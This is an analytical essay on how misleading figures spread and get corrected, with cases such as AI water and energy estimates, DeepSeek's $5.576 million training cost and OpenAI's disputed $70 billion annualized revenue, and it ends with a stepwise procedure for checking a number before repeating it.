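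Kinniment and colleagues' November update adds longer tasks, and its full title ends by describing capabilities as "getting harder to measure". One likely reason is that timing people on long tasks takes so many hours. If three professionals each attempted 100 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 8,100 hours in total, or about four years of full-time work for one person. With one-hour tasks, they would need 300 hours.

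Longer tasks are also harder to mark. Much of the work in AI research, such as choosing what to study next, has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single number for "AI capability" would hide the difference between how models do on tasks like these and on tasks a program can check.

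Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. A claim that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and he argues that no measure of AI capability has one. Even when capability is measured in hours, nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an advance as going from 13 to 26. His argument weakens claims that intelligence is rising exponentially, but it does less to undermine a plain reading of the chart, which is that models now complete tasks they recently could not.

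### Do the errors lean one way?

The people who repeat a number are easier to sort by their views on AI than the people who calculated it. OpenAI and its executive produced numbers that were too high, as one might expect of enthusiasts, but the low numbers did not come from sceptics. The 95% came from a group that promotes AI agents, and the 19% came from METR, whose time-horizon chart is popular with people who expect rapid progress.

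Counting the high and low errors would prove little, because these cases are famous ones rather than a random sample. Old figures, however, do tend to be too low. If horizons double every 131 days, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.6, and a year-old figure by a factor of seven. The mistake that METR corrected for Claude Opus 4.6 was equivalent to only about five weeks of progress. At that pace, a reader who wants to know what AI can do today will be further off if they ignore a figure's date than if they miss an error of that size.

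Because the internet and AI have both improved since they were measured, old figures overstate how much energy the internet uses per gigabyte and understate what AI can do.

Still, most of these numbers did not become misleading through age. The bar-exam percentile, the Erdős announcement and the 95% were misleading on the day they appeared, mostly because it was unclear whom GPT-4 had outperformed, who considered the problems unsolved, and what the 95% was a percentage of. Only the 19% was sound when METR published it and became misleading mainly because people kept using it. Corrections also go out of date. Martínez's 62nd percentile is a better figure than OpenAI's 90th for GPT-4 in 2023, but it is a poor guide to how a model released in 2026 would do on the exam.

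## Do corrections catch up with the numbers they correct?

Critics found some of these errors within days and others only after months. Authors did not always admit their errors, and even when they did, people often kept repeating the numbers.

The correction to the Chilean water figure went about as well as a correction can. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, had challenged the figure by mid-November 2025, and Karen Hao acknowledged on Twitter that month that there was a substantial error, WIRED (2025) reported. On 17 December, Hao (2025) published the mislabelled government document, her arithmetic and a new sentence for the book. She thanked Masley and took full responsibility. Later printings should include the new sentence, but copies already sold still contain the error.

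| Claim | Who found the error | How long it took | Author's response | Was the original changed? | Repeated later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The internet uses 8% of US electricity (1999) | Berkeley Lab | 6 months | Rejected it | No known change | *Newsweek*, 2002 |
| Half an hour of streaming equals a four-mile drive (2019) | Kamiya | 4 months | Accepted it after 8 months | Big Think corrected its article | Facebook, 2022 |
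| An email uses a bottle of water (2024) | Stevens, then others | 18 days | Gave a lower figure for current systems in 2026 | No known change | *Newsweek*, 2026 |
| A data centre could use 1,000 times as much water as Cerrillos (2025) | Masley | 6 months | Accepted it within weeks | Yes, for later printings | In copies already sold |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (2025) | Bloom | Days | Deleted the post | Deleted | None known |

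The four-mile claim kept spreading after several corrections. Big Think added one to its article on 24 January 2020 and deleted its tweet. But in July 2022 a screenshot of the tweet was circulating on Facebook, Twitter and meme pages. The screenshot didn't link to the corrected article, so people who saw it had no easy way to find the correction. Hugo (2022), in *No, watching 30 minutes of Netflix does not release the same amount*, rated the claim false for PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and calculated that driving four miles emits about as much as 45 hours of Netflix. The Shift Project had admitted its mistake two years earlier.

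Efoui Hess and Geist made the think tank's own correction easy to misread by asking in its title whether The Shift Project had "really" overestimated. Kamiya's fact-check also kept a mistake. In December 2020, the updated version on the IEA's website still traced the 1.6 kg figure to the July 2019 report, although the think tank had explained six months earlier that it came from an interview.

Masley's *I might have found the specific way* lists three outlets that repeated the bottle-of-water figure in early 2026: Business Energy UK, *Newsweek* and Katie Couric Media. Snopes, another fact-checking site, had repeated it in January 2025. None of the four could have quoted the lower figure, which Masley obtained from Ren in May 2026, but critics had been publishing reasons to doubt the bottle-of-water figure since October 2024. Bateman and Masley still thought the figure worth challenging in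 July 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (2026).

### Retracted papers

Science has a more formal system, in which journals publish retraction notices and databases mark the papers as retracted. Many researchers still cite retracted papers. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. In open-access articles, they found 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited these papers after the year of retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

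Some of the other 95% may not have relied on the false result, since authors often cite a paper only as background. Citations also declined over time. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that 30% of the retracted papers with any citations had more of them after retraction than before. Such counts can mislead, because a paper that a journal retracts soon after publication has much more time to collect citations after retraction than before it.

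Authors are more likely to mention a retraction when the paper is notorious. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* covers the study that falsely linked vaccination to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully in 2010. The share of citing works that mentioned the retraction rose from 38% between 2005 and 2010 to 72% between 2011 and 2018.

A retraction notice can't help readers who never see the paper's name. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study in which 35 articles described the methods or results of an earlier paper that has been retracted. Another 161 works cited those articles, and 23 of those works used information from the retracted paper without citing it directly. Headline numbers usually spread this way, and no database marks withdrawn numbers that appear in newspapers.

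### Do corrections change people's minds?

Chan and Albarracín's prominent study *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) seemed to show that correcting scientific misinformation does not work. It combined 205 results from experiments with 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk it were "on average, not successful".

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, explained the problem with that average, which combined two measures: how much a correction reduced a false belief, counted as positive, and how much of the belief remained, counted as negative. If a correction removes half of a false belief, the two cancel out and the correction appears to have done nothing. When Simmons separated the measures, he found that people did correct their beliefs, but not completely. He also warned against quoting his own averages, because the experiments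 were so different.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism. They counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used the study as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, counted only six and wrote that they had never suggested corrections had no effect. They had combined the measures because only 28% of the experiments reported both, and because the combined data showed less sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Those are reasonable grounds for using a combined measure, but "not successful" was a misleading headline for it.

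False information may have little influence once it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, false information still had some influence after a correction, but the correlation was only 0.05. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and worse when people had heard the claim many times or the correction came late. Mills's 8% was therefore likely to be hard to correct, because people heard it for months before the Berkeley memo and Mills never withdrew it.

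Explaining how an error arose does not seem to make a correction much more effective. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) had 365 Americans read invented tweets about a warehouse fire, which early reports blamed on carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. Some participants later read only that this was false, while others also read that it had been an honest mistake or a lie. All the corrections made people less likely to mention the paint and cylinders when answering questions about the fire, but those that explained the error worked no better than the one that didn't. A second experiment, about a van crash, gave the same result. Telling readers that someone confused bits with bytes may therefore persuade them no more than telling them the number is wrong, although it does let other people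 check the correction.

Giving people an alternative explanation to replace the false one is more promising. In three studies, Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that this consistently weakened the false explanation's influence. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, note that in earlier experiments it often did not remove that influence entirely. Their own experiment, with 435 people, suggests that a correction from a credible source works better, but only if readers know who the source is before they read the correction.

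These experiments replaced one cause of an event with another, and replacing numbers may work differently. Critics don't need a rival total to refute an estimate, but the experiments still suggest a practical reason to offer one. Readers may find it easier to give up 8% if someone offers them 1%, the figure Koomey refused to let Mills quote.

The effects of even a successful correction can wear off. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple reminders about accuracy made these effects last significantly longer.

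### Does refutation take ten times the effort?

The common saying that refuting a false claim takes ten times as much effort as making it began as a quip in a 2013 tweet by Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer. Koomey likewise wrote that inventing a "factoid" is much quicker than debunking it, but neither of them measured the difference.

The effort of correcting a number, relative to producing it, varies widely. The streaming figure took someone a moment of mental arithmetic, whereas Kamiya had to build a model to correct it and the think tank wrote a 29-page reply, which is far more than ten times the effort. But Masley needed only two divisions to see that the figure for Cerrillos was impossible. Showing that a number can't be right is often quick, but working out the correct one takes longer, and reaching everyone who saw the wrong one may be impossible.

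### Correcting too far

People who reject a number that is too high may replace it with one that is too low. Google's figure of 0.26 ml of water per prompt, for example, leaves out water used at power stations. Someone who swaps the older figure of 519 ml per email for Google's will conclude that the older one was 2,000 times too high. When both figures count the same uses of water, the older one is about 500 times as high.

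Masley made a similar jump. He estimated that the bottle figure was 50 to 250 times too high, but also wrote that the water used in the data centre itself was 1,600 times less than a bottle. The larger number seems to come from taking the top of his range and also counting only the water used in the data centre. He said which water he was counting, but a reader who remembers only "1,600 times" will overstate the error.

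The Carbon Trust's figure for streaming, 55 g an hour, leaves out the manufacture of viewing devices, as Keilbach points out. Sources disagree about how much this would add. Using the screen accounts for about 28 g of the 55 g. The IEA puts manufacturing at about a third of a television's lifetime emissions, which would add 14 g an hour. The broadcasters' study that Keilbach cites for comparison attributes 80% to emissions before use, mainly from manufacturing, which would add 112 g. The total would then be between 69 and 167 g. Even the higher figure is only about a twentieth of The Shift Project's original claim of 3,200 g, so that claim was still badly wrong.

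Others conclude from a refuted number that there is no problem. Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's calculation that American data centres used about 0.2% of the country's fresh water in 2023, mostly to support the internet rather than AI. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is draining the nation's water, but it is a national average, and data centres can take a large share of one town's supply, as Google's do in The Dalles.

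### Revision notes, calculations and disclosure

The simplest remedy is a dated note like the one the IEA added when Kamiya lowered his estimate for streaming. In 2025, Keilbach used the new value and told her readers that Kamiya had updated it. A note works less well if the old claim stays in the article's opening, as it did in *Time*'s story about the iPhone, and people who see only a screenshot may never see the note.

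Publishing a calculation makes its errors easier to find. For example, The Shift Project's spreadsheet made it easier for Kamiya to find the errors in its estimate. Ren did not publish his calculation, and more than a year and a half later people were still arguing about where the 140 Wh came from. People who publish their spreadsheets risk embarrassment, but if they don't, others have to rely partly on guesswork to correct the numbers.

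Many of the bad estimates began because companies had not published the real figures. After Netflix reported its electricity use for 2019, Kamiya could show that the estimates for its streaming were far too high. AI developers, however, have been disclosing less. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share of new models whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By early 2025, most new models came with too little information for outsiders even to estimate these figures. In May 2025, such models handled 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models.

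Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require detailed, independently checked reports, broken down by model. They argue that competition doesn't make this impossible, since food companies compete and still print their ingredients. Their case is strong because outsiders cannot work out a closed model's energy use from first principles.

Governments would also have to specify what the reports count. Under market-based accounting, a company that buys renewable-energy certificates can report low emissions even if its data centre runs on a coal-heavy grid. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the local grid, and Luccioni and colleagues want to make it compulsory. Netflix's 2023 report gives three emissions totals for each year, one for each accounting method it uses. Keilbach objects that such reports confuse readers, but that is a better reason to standardise the format than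 to publish less.

Disclosure also does little to stop the spread of numbers that are already popular. Google and OpenAI published figures for energy per prompt in 2025, but outlets were still repeating the bottle-of-water claim the following year. Disclosure would not have prevented the mistake about Cerrillos either, because the error was in the government's figures for the residents, not in Google's.

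## How can a number be tested before it is repeated?

Corrections reach only some of the people who saw the original number, so the best time to find an error is before repeating it. Koomey and colleagues examined each of the four energy figures in three stages. They began by setting definitions and boundaries, such as which part of the Arctic refuge an oil estimate covered. Next they assessed the data by considering the source's credibility and possible bias and comparing the figure with independent ones. Finally, they asked whether the argument's conclusion followed from the data and was relevant to the decision at hand. They argue that a reader should be able to reproduce any number from its published documentation with a simple calculation, and that a source with no documentation is suspect.

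For someone about to repeat a number, these stages can become a procedure:

1. Find the first source. Follow the citations back to whoever measured or calculated the number.
2. Restate the number as a full sentence, with its unit, its date, the conditions behind it and, for a percentage, what it is a percentage of.
3. Recompute it from the inputs in the source.
4. Cross-check it against a known total, as Kamiya did with Netflix's reported electricity use, or against a physical limit.
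5. Count the independent sources. Ten articles that copied one report count as one.
6. Ask what result would have gone unpublished.

It makes sense to start with the source and the wording, because you can't check a number until you know what it counts. But finding the source is not enough, as the mislabelled Chilean document showed.

### DeepSeek's $6 million model

In January 2025 many people repeated the claim that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its model for under $6 million. On 27 January shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell almost 17%, reducing the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that DeepSeek had triggered the sell-off because its models appeared to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the training cost.

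The first source is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which the company had published the month before. It measures training in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one AI chip) and multiplies the total by $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
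| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Written as a full sentence, the claim is much narrower than the popular version: "In December 2024 DeepSeek estimated that the final training of its V3 model would cost $5.576 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour."

The sentence is about V3, and its total does not cover the training of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20th. Much of the excitement that month was about R1. DeepSeek had also used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and the 5,000 hours of post-training probably do not include the work of building that model.

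The total also covers only the final training. DeepSeek wrote that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes.) The total leaves out salaries too, because it counts only chip time.

The $2 an hour is an assumed rent. DeepSeek may not have rented the chips at all, since it referred to "our cluster" of 2,048 chips. A commercial rent normally includes a share of what the chips cost to buy, so the total covers some of the hardware cost, but a company that wanted to own such a cluster would need far more than $6 million. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. The total stays "under $6 million" only if the assumed rent is below about $2.15 an hour.

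DeepSeek's arithmetic is right. The company reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. With 2,048 chips, that takes 54 days, which agrees with the company's "less than two months".

All those inputs come from DeepSeek, so they show only that its account is consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers a better test by estimating the computing work from the model's design and general formulas. It arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, almost entirely because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour, about $1.16. The reported hours are therefore believable for one training run of a model like V3, but this check can't show how many experiments came before that run.

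Recomputing also catches copying errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which describes an automated system for checking research reports, includes a claim that V3 needed "2,788M" GPU-hours. A human annotator marked the claim as correct, but the automated checker flagged the figure as a thousand times too high. At $2 an hour, that many GPU-hours would have cost $5.6 billion, and DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed 155 years to complete them. But the checker also wrongly described the $5.6 million figure as a community estimate that DeepSeek had not explicitly reported. As evidence, it quoted the abstract of DeepSeek's report, which gives the hours but not the dollar figure, which is in the introduction.

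I know of no published total for DeepSeek's spending to compare with the figure.

Without a figure for DeepSeek's other work, the nearest substitute is the capacity of its cluster. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, more than six times the headline number. This doesn't show what DeepSeek spent, but it indicates how much other work one such cluster could have done.

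*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), *LLMs4All* (2025) and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) all give the same cost, but they amount to one source because only DeepSeek counted the hours.

DeepSeek reported that V3's training had no setback serious enough to force the company to repeat work. A company whose run failed halfway, or cost ten times as much, would have had less reason to publish the cost. Published training costs are therefore probably lower than typical ones.

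### What the $6 million supports

The figure is good evidence that a skilled team could carry out the final training of a model like V3 with about 2.8 million GPU-hours. It does not show that DeepSeek developed the model for under $6 million, or that a newcomer could. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, lists the $5.576 million under "Cost" in a table. A government that budgeted that amount could pay for the final training but not for the research and staff needed to reach it.

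Comparisons with other companies are even less reliable. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* puts V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, which implies that each of those cost about $280 million. *LLMs4All* compares V3's cost with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which is 9 to 18 times as much. GPT-4 was also 21 months older, and outside estimates of its cost may include different expenses.

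A comparison that counts the same costs for both models looks less dramatic. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million GPU-hours for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. At $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI can develop a new model for that amount. Gpt-oss is smaller than V3 and came out later, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI was equally efficient in 2024.

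The investors' argument needed checking as well as the number. Even if training had become much cheaper, Nvidia would not necessarily sell fewer chips, because cheaper training might lead more companies to train models.

### OpenAI's $70 billion

On 29 September 2026, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, on the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Madison Mills is not the Mark Mills of the 1999 estimate. Annualized revenue projects a short period's sales over a whole year, often by multiplying one month's sales by 12. It is a rate, like power, so the report did not mean that OpenAI had taken in $70 billion in a year.

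Nine days later, Madison Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion rather than $70 billion. The two figures used different system boundaries, meaning they differed in what they counted as revenue. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, but the September article did not mention this.

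A cross-check against the previous quarter's revenue would have raised the question. The September article said that annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, so it must have started at about $41 billion. But OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be only about $27 billion.

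A second check uses OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, which was $10 billion according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The table assumes steady growth through the quarter. The 77% comes from *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

| | If $50 billion in September | If $70 billion in September |
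|---|---|---|
| Growth during the quarter | 77% | 70% |
| Annualized revenue at the start | $28 billion | $41 billion |
| Revenue for the quarter | About $10 billion | About $14 billion |

Only the lower figure fits OpenAI's own accounts. The higher figure, $70 billion, may still be a fair estimate by Anthropic's method, but it can't be listed with OpenAI's other revenue figures without a label.

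Counting sources for the $70 billion figure is harder because its origin is disputed. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, describes the different accounts. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, traced the earlier reports to a single investor's estimate. If that is right, the many reports in September all came from one source.

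Technology shares fell on the day of the correction. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%, although OpenAI's sales had not changed. The next day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by year-end. An undated "$70 billion" could now mean either an estimate for September by one accounting method or a forecast for December.

### Where the procedure fails

Some numbers depend on secret data, so outsiders can't recompute them, but they can still rule out impossible values. Masley did this when he compared the 140 Wh figure for an email with a server that draws 10 kW. This often leaves a wide range, and anyone quoting it should say who made the estimate and what they assumed.

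A forecast can't be checked against the actual figure until its date arrives, but its implications can be tested sooner. To go from $50 billion to $70 billion by December, OpenAI's annualized revenue would have to grow by 40% in a quarter, less than it grew in the previous quarter. The forecast is conceivable, but past growth doesn't guarantee it, and OpenAI was raising money from the investors who heard it.

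Expert probabilities are the hardest numbers to test. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction, and a good record on short-term questions is only weak evidence of skill at estimating it. It still helps to find the first source and restate the claim, because this shows what question the experts answered. A headline about the extinction survey, for example, should at least give the survey's date and mention that the question also covered severe disempowerment.

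### How to quote an uncertain number

A useful range has a stated basis and a date. For the Arctic refuge, a writer could say: "In 1998 the US Geological Survey estimated that oil companies could profitably recover between 0.7 and 7 billion barrels from the disputed area at $20 a barrel, with an average estimate of 3.2 billion." The Survey gave a 95% chance that the amount was at least the lower figure and a 5% chance that it was at least the higher. Of the 43 estimates that Koomey and colleagues examined in news stories, only four came with an oil price and only two with the area they covered.

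*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) shows how little space this takes. Its researchers put their chip costs at $4,040, for 2,020 GPU-hours at $2 each. They label the price as an assumption close to the year's median, note that they left out an unrecorded warm-up period, and give a second way of counting that raises the hours by 6%. They also say that they counted only the time the chips were in use. On average, three of the eight chips were active, so a reader who had to rent all eight for the whole period could expect to pay almost three times as much.

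The $5.576 million figure is also more precise than an assumed hourly rent can justify. It would be more honest to describe the same 2.8 million hours as costing "roughly $4 million to $8 million, at $1.50 to $3 an hour."

Some numbers that fail one of these checks are still worth using. People have to make decisions, and without an estimate they tend to assume that a quantity is zero or won't change. Either assumption would have been badly wrong for data centres' electricity use after 2018.

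A wide range can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose experts put the chance of a $1 billion accident at anywhere from 1% to 10%, which makes the expected loss $10 million to $100 million. A precaution that reliably prevents the accident is worth buying at $5 million, whichever expert is right. At $50 million, it is worth buying only if the true chance is above 5%. A better estimate is worth paying for only in the second case, where it could change the decision.
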